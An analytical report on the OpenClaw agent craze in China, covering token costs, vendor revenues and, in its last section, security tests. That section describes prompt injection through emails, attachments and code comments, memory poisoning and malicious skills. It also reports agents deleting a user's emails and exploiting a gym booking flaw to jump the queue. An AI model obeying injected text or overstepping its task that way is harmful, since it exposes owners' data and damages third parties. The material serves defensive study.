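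*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) says that every call also includes the full instructions of every enabled skill. OpenClaw's documentation mentions only the short entry for each skill, and it is more likely to be right about the program's design. The difference in tokens would be large for someone with dozens of long skills.

A chatbot also rereads the conversation before each answer, but it usually makes one call per message and then waits for the user to type another. OpenClaw makes a new call after every tool result, so one request for an email summary can lead to ten calls without further input from the user. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that a person sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

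### The sum for a task of n calls

Suppose the fixed text takes F tokens and each round adds d tokens to the record, counting both the tool call and its result. The first call sends F tokens, the second F + d, the third F + 2d, and so on. Over n calls the model reads

nF + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The first part grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number, because every later call resends each result. The table uses illustrative round numbers, F = 20,000 and d = 2,000.

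| Calls | Fixed text | Record of the task, resent | Total read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 90,000 | 290,000 |
| 20 | 400,000 | 380,000 | 780,000 |
| 40 | 800,000 | 1,560,000 | 2,360,000 |

Doubling the number of calls from 10 to 20 multiplies the total number of tokens by 2.7, and doubling it again to 40 triples the total. With these numbers, a task would reach 1.9 million tokens after about 35 calls.

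Real tasks are less regular. A long web page can add far more than 2,000 tokens, and it costs more if the agent opens it early, because every later call includes it. Dong and Lu observed the same faster-than-proportional growth in a working installation of OpenClaw. The growth slows when OpenClaw condenses the conversation, but that may not happen for a long time, because the program allows up to a million tokens in a single call for recent Claude models.

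### Scheduled runs

An OpenClaw agent checks for work every half hour, or 48 times a day, and by default each check runs in the agent's main conversation. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a run with a full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens. At that size, an agent reads 4.8 million tokens a day even if it finds nothing to do.

A new user with a short history would use far fewer tokens. Users can also change a setting to start each check in a fresh session, which cuts use to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per check, or at most 240,000 a day. But this setting is off by default, and a beginner is unlikely to look for it. The program skips the check if the user's checklist file is empty, but still calls the model if the file is missing.

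### What researchers measured

The Fudan figure comes from *SEA-Eval*, by Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), who tested whether agents get more efficient with practice. They gave five agents 12 easy tasks on websites and on the computer itself. Each agent started with an empty memory and did the same task three times, then two variants with details such as the file name changed. The agents could keep what they learned between runs.

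| Agent | Model | First run | Third run | Average of all five runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,905,000 | 1,119,000 | 1,170,000 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 356,000 | 227,000 | 277,000 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 252,000 | 100,000 | 144,000 | 91.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 129,000 | 115,000 | 125,000 | 85.0% |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 199,000 | 64,000 | 115,000 | 95.0% |

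Hermes and GenericAgent are open-source agents, while Claude Code and Codex are the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

On the first run OpenClaw used almost 15 times as many tokens as Codex, but Codex ran on a different model. The researchers also stopped Codex, Claude Code and Hermes after 15 minutes, while OpenClaw had no such limit. The limit restricted how many tokens the three could use on a task that was going badly, and probably prevented some successes. Jiang and colleagues warn that caching, which lets a vendor reuse text it has already processed, makes the low token counts for Codex and Claude Code hard to interpret.

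The comparison with GenericAgent is fairer, because both agents used the same model without the time limit, and OpenClaw still needed about ten times as many tokens over the five runs. But the researchers probably had an interest in the result, since GenericAgent comes from a joint laboratory of people from Fudan and a Shenzhen company, and the SEA-Eval team is also at Fudan. This is a good reason to be careful about GenericAgent's first place, but a weaker reason to doubt that OpenClaw was wasteful, because three agents with no connection to Fudan also used far fewer tokens than OpenClaw.

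GenericAgent's developers have published their own token counts, which show a much smaller gap. On five long office and research tasks using Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw averaged 633,000 tokens, Claude Code 537,000 and GenericAgent 189,000. OpenClaw made 15 calls per task and Claude Code made 33, so each OpenClaw call used more than twice as many tokens. The developers also installed 20 skills on each agent, used the agents heavily for a while, and then sent each one just the word "Hello". OpenClaw passed 43,000 tokens to the model, Claude Code and Codex 23,000 to 24,000, and GenericAgent 2,300.

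OpenClaw's disadvantage in token use depends a lot on the task. It used almost eight times as many tokens as Claude Code on the first run of SEA-Eval's easy tasks, but only 18% more on the long ones. The finding that each call contains a large amount of text is more consistent.

SEA-Eval also found little evidence that "raising" a lobster makes it cheaper to run. OpenClaw's average token use fell by 41% between the first run and the third, but the median change was close to zero, so a few tasks must account for most of the saving. When the researchers put unrelated tasks in between, OpenClaw's token use on a similar task rose by a median of 22%. An agent may still become more useful to its owner as it collects notes and skills, but these tests did not measure that.

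### What 1.9 million tokens cost

Suppose a vendor charges $1.20 per million input tokens. The first run in SEA-Eval, at 1.905 million tokens, would then cost about $2.29.

Caching can make the run much cheaper. The vendor keeps the processed text for a limited time and charges less if the next call begins with the same text. This suits agents well, because each call is mostly the previous call with something added at the end. If the vendor could take 90% of the tokens from its cache at $0.24 per million, the same run would cost about $0.64. It would still use the same number of tokens, so token counts alone are a poor guide to the bill.

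Both sums leave out the cost of the tokens the model writes. In another test by GenericAgent's developers, OpenClaw read 2.6 million tokens and wrote 40,000. At that ratio and an output price of $6 per million tokens, output would add about 18 cents to each sum, or about 8% to the $2.29 and 28% to the $0.64.

Scheduled runs benefit less from caching. If the vendor deletes the stored text after a few minutes, a user whose agent runs a check every half hour pays the full price each time, a total of $5.76 a day for 4.8 million tokens. OpenClaw's documentation suggests setting the interval between checks slightly shorter than the life of the cache, for example 55 minutes for a cache that lasts an hour.

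In Caixin Global, Yang Fangxian compared the cost of running the same two tasks on a Chinese model, about 1 yuan, and on a foreign model, $9. The Chinese model's cost works out to about 7 cents per task, which buys about 210,000 tokens at the prices above with 90% caching. Yang's tasks must therefore have been much smaller than SEA-Eval's or run at a much lower price.

The foreign model cost about 64 times as much as the Chinese one, which is harder to explain. Price per token could account for the whole gap only if the foreign model were priced at $77 per million tokens and the Chinese one at $1.20, and vendors usually charge far less than $77. The foreign model probably used more tokens as well, or Yang was counting a discount on the Chinese one. Chinese models were certainly cheaper, but the 64-fold ratio is unreliable.

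### Users' bills

The tech blogger Yuan Guoxing gave a range of costs on the social network Weibo, in a post that Global Voices translated. With a cheap Chinese model, an agent cost 30 to 80 yuan ($4.30 to $11.60) a month, which was barely enough to keep it running. Using it for real work cost tens of yuan a day, or even more than a hundred. With the best foreign models, the cost rose to several hundred yuan a day, and perhaps over 10,000 a month. Renting a server added 50 to 200 yuan a month, while buying a new Mac Mini instead cost at least 4,300 yuan.

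Yuan was complaining about the craze and published no invoices, but the lower figures are believable. If a task of the size in SEA-Eval costs $0.64, 30 yuan would pay for six or seven. Ten a day would cost about 45 yuan. Someone who only wanted a short email summary each morning could spend much less.

The highest bills come from agents that get stuck, for example by repeating a failing tool call or rereading a large file at every step. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a simple query that should have needed a few hundred tokens but used millions, because the model kept fetching a whole file to compare. It puts the cost at up to several hundred dollars. These figures don't fit together well, since even 10 million tokens would cost only $12 at the price used above. Either the query used many more tokens or the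 model was extremely expensive.

Their main advice is sound anyway. They recommend buying prepaid credit instead of linking a credit card, so that the service stops when the money runs out. They also recommend stopping any task that takes far longer than it should and checking the vendor's usage page every week.

OpenClaw has commands that show the tokens used by each reply and the size of each part of the prompt. A user can condense a long conversation by typing `/compact`, shrink screenshots, limit check-ins to certain hours, or give simple jobs to a cheaper model. A small model on the user's own computer costs nothing per token, though it is more likely to make mistakes. These measures work, but most people who had paid a stranger to install OpenClaw lacked the understanding of how it builds its calls that they require.

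### Claude subscriptions

Outside China, many heavy users had avoided paying by the token by connecting OpenClaw to a Claude subscription, which cost from $20 a month and had usage limits. OpenClaw's settings for such accounts run check-ins once an hour. With a full history, these check-ins still use 72 million tokens a month, before counting the user's own requests.

Anthropic stopped this on 4 April. Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw but had to pay separately, either at the ordinary price per token or through a system called "extra usage". Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." The company offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*.

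The Next Web (2026) reported that costs rose by up to 50 times for some users. At that rate, a $20 subscriber would pay $1,000 a month, which is plausible only if their agent ran almost constantly. Steinberger, who by then worked for Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He had a point about the disruption, but a fixed price that suits people typing questions is bound to lose money on programs that run all night.

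In May Anthropic announced a compromise. Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents, depending on their plan. Agents would draw on it at the ordinary price per token, and any unused credit would expire at the end of the month, VentureBeat reported. Many customers were angry about this too, and some said they were moving to Codex.

Anthropic then paused the plan on 15 June with a notice in its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). According to the notice, third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits", which suggests that subscribers could again run outside agents on their plans, more than two months after Anthropic had stopped them. In October the company added monthly credits to its more expensive plans without changing those limits.

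### The black market in tokens

Most people in China who used OpenClaw-based agents ran them on Chinese models, so these changes had little direct effect on them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and bans accounts it suspects are run by people there. People who wanted Claude bought accounts on the shopping site Taobao or through Telegram, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

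They could also buy tokens from a "transfer station" (中转站), a server outside China that passes the customer's requests to Anthropic through the seller's accounts and sends back the answers. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found that buyers mostly paid about 10% of the official price.

Sellers have several ways to charge so little. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found resellers abusing free trials and sending requests through companies' unprotected customer service bots. Some transfer stations use stolen login details, replace Claude with another model, or sell customers' prompts and answers as training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*.

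ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026) lists a Chinese report of 30 March that attributed a black market in tokens to the OpenClaw craze. The craze probably enlarged this market more than it created it. Agents gave people a reason to want more tokens, but Anthropic's restrictions had already created demand for smuggled access.

Buying there is a worse idea for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent's calls can contain the user's emails, files and stored memories, and the seller can read them all. If the seller has secretly swapped in a weaker model, the agent may also need more calls to finish a task, which reduces the savings. Even at a tenth of the price, Yang's two tasks would have cost $0.90, about six times as much as with the Chinese model.

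### Savings in later versions

OpenClaw's developers have reduced some of the waste. In February the program could send up to 20,000 characters from each file in the working folder, according to an early copy of OpenClaw's documentation, but by May the limit was 12,000. Builderforce's *Token Use and Costs* gives the combined limit for these files as 150,000 characters, which has since fallen to 60,000. For someone whose files had reached the old combined limit, this removes about 22,500 tokens from every call, or nearly 800,000 from a task of 35 calls. Someone with short files saves nothing, and the record of the task grows as before.

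The developers also turned the scheduled check into an ordinary job called "Proactive check", which users can edit or delete. It waits until the agent is idle. But by default, OpenClaw still runs it every 30 minutes in the main conversation, so users with a long history pay for that history again at each check unless they change the job.

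## How model vendors and cloud companies earned money

OpenClaw users spent heavily on tokens, which brought in revenue for the companies that sold them. Two model vendors listed in Hong Kong grew quickly in the first half of 2026. Zhipu's revenue was about five times what it had been a year earlier, and MiniMax's was about four times, but each company lost more than twice its revenue. Alibaba, which sells models and rents out servers, made a profit on its cloud business.

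### What customers paid for

Model vendors earn money most directly by charging for the tokens used, whichever company's agent makes the calls. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) puts a heavy user's consumption at up to 50 million tokens a day. Processing tokens requires expensive chips, so a vendor can sell a lot of them and still lose money if its price is too low.

Customers on a monthly plan pay a fixed fee for a limited number of tokens. The vendor gains when they leave part of their allowance unused, and the limit protects it from agents that run all night. Cloud companies also sold such plans, including Alibaba Cloud's Coding Plan for OpenClaw users.

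Only cloud companies earn money from renting out servers. If each of the 100,000 customers who had deployed OpenClaw on Tencent's Lighthouse servers paid 50 to 200 yuan a month, the range Yuan Guoxing gave for renting a server, Tencent would take in 5 to 20 million yuan a month. At the higher figure, a year's revenue would be about 0.3% of what Tencent spent on capital equipment in 2025.

The companies also hoped that agents would bring customers to their other services. Shen Meng of the investment bank Chanson & Co. called OpenClaw a very good opportunity for this, according to China Daily's *Tencent, Zhipu shares jump on AI agents tapping into OpenClaw* (2026). Someone who rents a server for an agent may later need a database or more storage. These extra sales benefit large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent much more than a vendor that sells little besides its models. Income from them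 is the hardest to measure because the companies' accounts list it under other products.

Token counts overstate sales because some tokens were free. On 11 March, China's National Supercomputing Internet platform offered every user 10 million free OpenClaw tokens, valid for two weeks (Caixin Global, 2026). That would have been enough for about five easy tasks of the size in the Fudan test.

### OpenRouter's counts and the national total

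Many reports that Chinese vendors were profiting from OpenClaw relied on figures from OpenRouter, an international marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. In its weekly ranking of 24 February, the ten most-used models processed about 8.7 trillion tokens, of which Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion, or 61%. China Innovation Watch's summary wrongly gives this as 61% of all tokens on OpenRouter, although the count excludes every model below tenth place.

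According to *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026), Chinese models processed 9.857 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 March and American models processed 3.007 trillion. But OpenRouter's total for that week was 22.7 trillion, so these figures leave out 9.8 trillion. They probably cover only the leading models, since six Chinese models in the top nine alone processed 9.82 trillion. Chinese models therefore processed at least 43% of the total, and their lead of more than three to one may hold only among the most popular models.

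Chinese models had become popular with these developers. Their share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than half by the summer of 2026, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the top five models were all Chinese at one point in mid-July.

OpenClaw accounts for only part of this. Li cites analysts who put its share of token use at about 20% at its peak. OpenRouter serves mainly developers outside China. People in China who use AutoClaw or DuClaw normally reach the model through Zhipu or Baidu, and OpenRouter's figures don't include those tokens or the ones that developers anywhere buy directly from a vendor.

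China's official figure is far larger. In March the National Data Administration said that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*). This is about 100,000 tokens a day per person. In late March, OpenRouter processed 3.2 trillion tokens a day in total, and the Chinese models in Li's count processed 1.4 trillion, equal to 1% of the national figure.

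The national total presumably includes chatbots, search engines and companies' internal systems, so it can't be used to measure how much OpenClaw added. It is also a poor measure of income. According to Caixin Global (2025), Chinese customers spent only 1.29 billion yuan ($184 million) on using models through the cloud in the first half of 2025, and ByteDance had 37.5% of that market, which works out to about 480 million yuan. By late March 2026, its cloud division Volcano Engine had raised its revenue target for this business to more than 10 billion yuan, Li reports. That would be about ten times its rate in the first half of 2025.

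Such targets were risky because developers often switched models, which they could do by editing a setting. In late February, four of the five most-used models on OpenRouter came from MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek. In the last full week of March, the top four came from Xiaomi, StepFun, MiniMax and DeepSeek. These rankings support the warning in Li's article that token revenue "lacks stickiness".

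### Zhipu's model for lobsters

Zhipu made the most direct attempt to earn money from OpenClaw. On 16 March it released GLM-5-Turbo, a model it had optimized for OpenClaw starting in training. According to Zhipu, the model was better at calling tools, following long instructions, and running scheduled or lengthy jobs. It was also the company's first closed model since 2025, so customers could not run it themselves and other cloud companies could not host it.

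Zhipu's main evidence for the improvement was ZClawBench, a test it designed itself. Figures from OpenRouter give some outside support. VentureBeat reported that 0.67% of GLM-5-Turbo's tool calls on OpenRouter failed, against 2.33% to 6.41% for the older GLM-5, depending on the provider. If failures occur independently, a task of 35 calls would have at least one failed call 21% of the time with GLM-5-Turbo and 56% of the time with GLM-5 at its most reliable provider. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may have been used for different tasks, but a difference this large would matter to someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

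Zhipu's new model cost 20% more per token than GLM-5 and on average 83% more than GLM-4.7, according to GMT8 Press' *Adjustment of the prices of some products* (2026). Zhipu had already raised prices in February. But on OpenRouter, the new model launched at $0.96 per million input tokens, slightly less than the $1.00 VentureBeat gives for GLM-5, and its output price was the same as GLM-5's, so developers abroad who bought it there avoided the increase.

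Zhipu also sold "lobster plans". Finet reports that 39 yuan a month bought 35 million tokens and 99 yuan bought 100 million, while companies could subscribe by number of employees. Both individual plans cost roughly 1 yuan (about 15 US cents) per million tokens, around a sixth of the input price on OpenRouter, though discounts for cached text would narrow the gap in practice. The smaller plan would cover about 18 tasks of the size in the Fudan test. For an agent with a long history, the default half-hourly checks alone would use it up in a week.

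Monthly plans also let a vendor that is short of chips raise the effective price of tokens at busy times without changing the customer's bill. Under the rules for Zhipu's team plans, for example, GLM-5-Turbo uses up the allowance three times as fast at peak hours.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, defended the price increase at a forum in Beijing on 27 March, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu Huazhang, responds to the price increase* (2026). He said OpenClaw had shown people that models could do work, not just talk, and that this required much more of them. He said the improvements had raised the model's costs and that long-term competition on low prices was bad for the whole industry. He also said the model used tokens more efficiently on complex tasks. It would need to use about 17% fewer tokens per task for customers to pay no more than before.

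Zhipu's accounts support part of this defence. After paying the direct costs of the service, the company kept only 18.9% of its revenue from selling model use in 2025, and only 3.3% in 2024, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The company also said that demand had exceeded its computing power since February. Thin margins and excess demand gave Zhipu good reason to raise prices. The claim that GLM-5-Turbo cost more to run is harder to reconcile with the model's lower price on OpenRouter, though Zhipu may have set that price to attract foreign developers.

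Zhipu reported 100,000 subscribers to the plans within two days and 400,000 within 20. If all 400,000 had kept one of the two individual plans, they would have paid between 16 and 40 million yuan a month. Zhipu's income from selling use of its models averaged 138 million yuan a month in the first half of the year, so the plans could have supplied between 11% and 29% of it. The true share depends on how many subscribers cancelled after the first month and how many bought company plans.

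### Moonshot AI and MiniMax

Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 earned more in 20 days than the whole company had earned in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. Weijin Research gives a similar account in *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw*, counting from the Spring Festival. Neither source gives an amount, and Moonshot, a private company, does not publish its accounts. Kimi K2.5 may have passed the 2025 total so quickly because that total was very small.

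It is also unclear who was paying. China Innovation Watch says that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became OpenClaw's default free model early in the year and that OpenClaw subsidised the computing. Some of Moonshot's new income may therefore have come from this subsidy, which could end at any time.

MiniMax released MaxClaw, an agent built on OpenClaw, in late February. By early March the company's annualised recurring revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current rate, had risen by 50% in two months to $150 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax shares surge in Hong Kong as OpenClaw boom drives token usage* (2026). MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, more than the $75 million it would have earned in six months at that rate.

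### Share prices

Investors reacted long before any of these results appeared. Jiang's *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally* reports that MiniMax's shares rose by about half in two days, gaining 23.8% on Monday 9 March and another 22.4% on Tuesday 10 March to close at HK$1,220. That Tuesday, Zhipu's shares rose 13% after it released AutoClaw, and Tencent's rose 7.3%, their best day in a year. China Daily reports that Citigroup called Tencent's WorkBuddy a "potential inflection point" for agents in mainland China.

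By then MiniMax was worth about $49 billion, which was more than Baidu and about 620 times MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79 million. Subscriptions to OpenClaw-based agents could not plausibly have justified this price. Investors were betting that agents of all kinds would multiply the demand for tokens and that MiniMax would remain one of the suppliers.

Investors remained enthusiastic about Zhipu after the official warnings that Bloomberg reported on 11 March. Its shares rose 14% on 16 March, the day it released GLM-5-Turbo, and 32% on 1 April, the day after it published its 2025 results. MiniMax's shares lost roughly a quarter of their value in a month. On 10 March they were up nearly 640% from their price at listing in January, but by 12 April the gain had fallen to about 470%.

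### Alibaba Token Hub

Alibaba set up Alibaba Token Hub on the day GLM-5-Turbo came out. It combined five units under the chief executive, Eddie Wu, including the laboratory that develops Alibaba's models, the Qwen business and the team behind the workplace agent Wukong. In a letter quoted by Gordon, Wu gave the hub's mission as "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens".

Alibaba gave away many of its models, and competition had driven down the price of tokens. But agents use so many more tokens than chatbots that they could bring in more money even at a low price, according to LexisNexis' *Alibaba’s AI strategy shift comes into focus with big bets on agents*. Alibaba could also earn from what agents buy, because it owns online shops and businesses in food delivery, travel and cinema tickets. When an agent orders dinner, Alibaba may receive the commission on the meal as well as any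 payment for the tokens. The analyst Ed Sander said that no other company could handle every step from the chatbot to the delivery.

Tencent and ByteDance would depend more on other companies to fulfil such orders. This gives Alibaba an advantage, but it was already spending heavily to use it. In February it launched a 3-billion-yuan coupon campaign to get people to shop through its Qwen chatbot. So many people took part that Alibaba had to shut the app down temporarily. The response was evidence of strong demand for coupons, but it didn't show whether people would shop this way at full price.

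### Results for the first half of 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax published their half-year results in August. The table compares these results with those for the same period of 2025. MiniMax's figure for sales of model use includes some other services for businesses. The adjusted losses exclude items such as share-based pay.

| Company and half-year | Revenue | From selling model use | Research and development | Adjusted loss |
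|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 191m yuan | 29m yuan | 1,595m yuan | 1,752m yuan |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954m yuan | 825m yuan | 2,131m yuan | 1,964m yuan |
| MiniMax, first half of 2025 | $30.4m | $9.2m | $124.3m | $138.7m |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $116.6m | $73.9m | $296.9m | $293.0m |

Even compared with the second half of 2025, when Zhipu earned about 161 million yuan from selling model use, this income grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. Zhang said on an earnings call at the end of March that it had reached an annual rate of about 1.7 billion yuan (Liu, 2026, *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*). That is about 142 million yuan a month, close to the monthly average for the whole half-year. Since January and February were presumably weaker, sales must have continued to grow after the March craze had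 passed.

OpenClaw was probably a secondary cause. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) names programming as the company's main source of revenue. Some customers may have run OpenClaw on a plan meant for programmers, so revenue from the two uses is hard to separate completely. But the number of daily calls from Zhipu's ten largest customers was 98 times higher by late August than at the start of the year, and those customers are very unlikely to be individuals running OpenClaw on their laptops.

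MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists the "rapid adoption" of its Token Plan as one reason for the company's growth. About 61% of MiniMax's revenue came from outside mainland China, where the Chinese craze could have had little direct effect. But its mainland revenue grew faster, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, as one would expect if the craze had helped.

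Quartz (2026) reported in June that Chinese vendors were also attracting companies that objected to the rising cost of the best American models, while new restrictions were affecting Anthropic's models.

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was close to a profit, because both spent far more on research than they earned from sales. Zhipu's margin on selling the use of its models had improved to 24.6%, but at that margin it would need to sell more than ten times as much to cover its research spending. MiniMax's overall margin was 17.9%, and it spent two and a half times its revenue on research alone.

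Weijin Research doubted in the spring that ordinary users could support a stable business, because they use few tokens and often have to finish the agent's work by hand. Zhipu's dependence on programming and a few very large customers fits this view, as does Tencent's decision to focus on WorkBuddy.

Cloud companies were better placed than model vendors. Yicai reported that Alibaba's cloud division had revenue of 61 billion yuan between July and September, 53% more than a year earlier. Its adjusted operating margin was 14.5%. AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan (Cheng, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*), more than 20 times what Zhipu earned from selling use of its models in six months.

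This was the thirteenth quarter in a row in which Alibaba's AI revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier, so the growth began in 2023, more than two years before OpenClaw existed. Alibaba also named car makers, financial companies and biotechnology firms among the customers whose use of its cloud was growing. It gave agents' expected demand for ordinary processors as one reason for buying more equipment. Its capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter, and the group as a whole paid out 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in.

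### The price war of summer 2026

In March, Chinese companies seemed able to charge more. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu all raised prices for AI services early in the year, as Zhipu had. On Zhipu's earnings call, its chairman, Liu Debing, said that prices and volume could both keep growing. He expected simple tasks to become very cheap or even free and difficult ones to remain expensive.

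Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 by up to 99% in response to DeepSeek's inexpensive V4 models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026). Use of MiMo-V2.5 on OpenRouter then rose about elevenfold in a week, to 1.7 trillion tokens. If the full cut had applied to all those tokens, Xiaomi would still have earned almost 90% less from this use than before.

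American companies also offered lower prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% on 30 July, and Anthropic released a model at half the price of its best one. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes both moves as attempts to keep customers who were leaving for Chinese alternatives.

A high place on OpenRouter could bring in little money. Over five days in early August, DeepSeek V4 Flash processed 11.31 trillion tokens there and GPT-5.6 Luna processed 3.54 trillion, according to *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026). The article cites an estimate by Huatai Securities that DeepSeek's model cost about 6 US cents per million tokens, 65% less than OpenAI's. At those prices, DeepSeek would have earned about $680,000 from more than three times the traffic,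 only slightly more than OpenAI's $610,000 or so.

On 6 August, DeepSeek said it would soon raise its prices significantly. Lv explains that agents had increased demand so much that the service was becoming unstable at busy times, and that at such low prices, more calls could mean larger losses. This supports Zhang's argument in March that low prices could not last, at least for companies without another business to pay for them.

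Zhipu's own prices changed much as Liu Debing had predicted. By late August its average price for model use had about doubled since the start of the year. That same month it released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of the earlier GLM-5.2. Zhipu said the new model also performed better, so some customers were bound to switch from the more expensive one.

Semafor reported in August that Chinese technology shares had fallen as the price war threatened margins. Zhipu's shares had lost nearly half their earlier value by the time it reported its half-year results, according to *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (Mo and Baptista, 2026). Analysts expected Zhipu's revenue to reach 5 billion yuan in 2026, about seven times the 2025 figure, but did not expect an adjusted profit until 2028.

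## Security weaknesses and tests of the Chinese versions

An OpenClaw agent can read its owner's private data, take in text written by strangers, and send data out. Many ordinary programs have one or two of these abilities. An agent that summarises email needs the first two and often gets the third, because people usually want it to answer messages too.

The combination is dangerous because a language model receives the owner's request, the instructions from a skill and the contents of a stranger's email as one long text, and has to distinguish orders from other text. If an email contains the sentence "forward the last invoice to this address", an ordinary mail program displays it, but an agent may forward the invoice. Krebs on Security (2026) described such agents as "blurring the lines between data and code".

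Taking away any one of the three abilities would prevent this kind of theft, but an agent that can't read strangers' text can't search the web or summarise email. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that this was "the fundamental tension in these kinds of systems". OpenClaw's developers can fix individual faults, but they can't easily remove the risk of an agent that acts on its own.

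Agents written separately from OpenClaw have the same problem. Many teams have borrowed its design ideas for their own software, according to 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026). Alibaba's QoderWork, for example, reads outside text while it has access to its owner's documents.

### Attacks and mistakes

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that an agent reads, so that the agent mistakes them for its user's orders. ByteDance SE Lab's *How Hidden Prompt Attacks Threaten OpenClaw Agents and the AgentArmor Defense* describes an employee who asks an OpenClaw agent to summarise a public industry report, where an attachment contains hidden instructions. The request is ordinary, and the employee may never notice the attack.

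Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. They asked it to review program code, and comments inside the file diverted it from the review. Nobody lost anything in the test, but agents routinely review files from other people.

Stored memory can make such an attack last. Zheng and colleagues summarise experiments by Tan and colleagues, who planted instructions in an agent's working folder over several steps. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that resisted single malicious messages well. An owner who emptied the folder to remove the instructions would also lose the agent's training.

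Malicious skills are a more direct danger, because the user installs the attacker's instructions. In January, Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. A malicious skill can also increase the owner's token bill. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which one made OpenClaw use up to nine times as many tokens as normal.

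Scanning skills for malware is an incomplete defence. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that ran three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged as dangerous, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. The scanners check for different things, such as known malware or risky wording, so an attacker can write a skill to get past one of them. Some of the disagreement probably comes from false alarms, so the number of flagged skills is a poor estimate of the number of malicious ones.

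*关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on a Chinese university's website, says that older versions of OpenClaw's Gateway accepted connections from other computers by default and that more than 340,000 installations worldwide were reachable from the public internet. Many of these may have required a password. In March the journalist Brian Krebs described hundreds of control panels that exposed complete configuration files, including model keys and login tokens. The number of unprotected installations was probably between these two figures.

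The same notice warns that someone paid to install OpenClaw may leave a backdoor on the computer. A user who cannot set up the software is unlikely to find the backdoor.

Agents can do damage without any attacker. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks OpenClaw to organise and archive old emails, after which the agent decides that many of them have expired and deletes them. They name no user or date, so this is better read as an illustration. In a case from August reported by TechSpot, an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved places months further ahead than the gym allowed and jumped the queue, which harmed the gym and its other members. Mistakes can also cost the owner money, most often through unexpected token bills.

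Vague requests make mistakes more likely. In an audit by Chen and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues summarise, the agent behaved safely in 58.9% of cases overall, but in none of the cases where the user's intention was ambiguous. This is a serious weakness in a product for beginners, because even a request as natural as "tidy up my inbox" is ambiguous.

### A test of six products

Wang and colleagues, from Xidian University in Xi'an and the telecoms company China Unicom, compared OpenClaw with five Chinese products based on it. They used 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the stages of an attack on a company's computers, from exploring the system to stealing data and destroying files. They tested OpenClaw itself with two models.

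The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, overall and in three of the categories. A dash means the paper does not name the model.

| Product | Model | Successes out of 205 | Overall | Exploring the system (29 cases) | Access to credentials (14 cases) | Sending data out (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 | 55.1% | 82.8% | 85.7% | 80.0% |
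| Zhipu's AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 | 49.8% | 75.9% | 57.1% | 13.3% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 41.0% | 69.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
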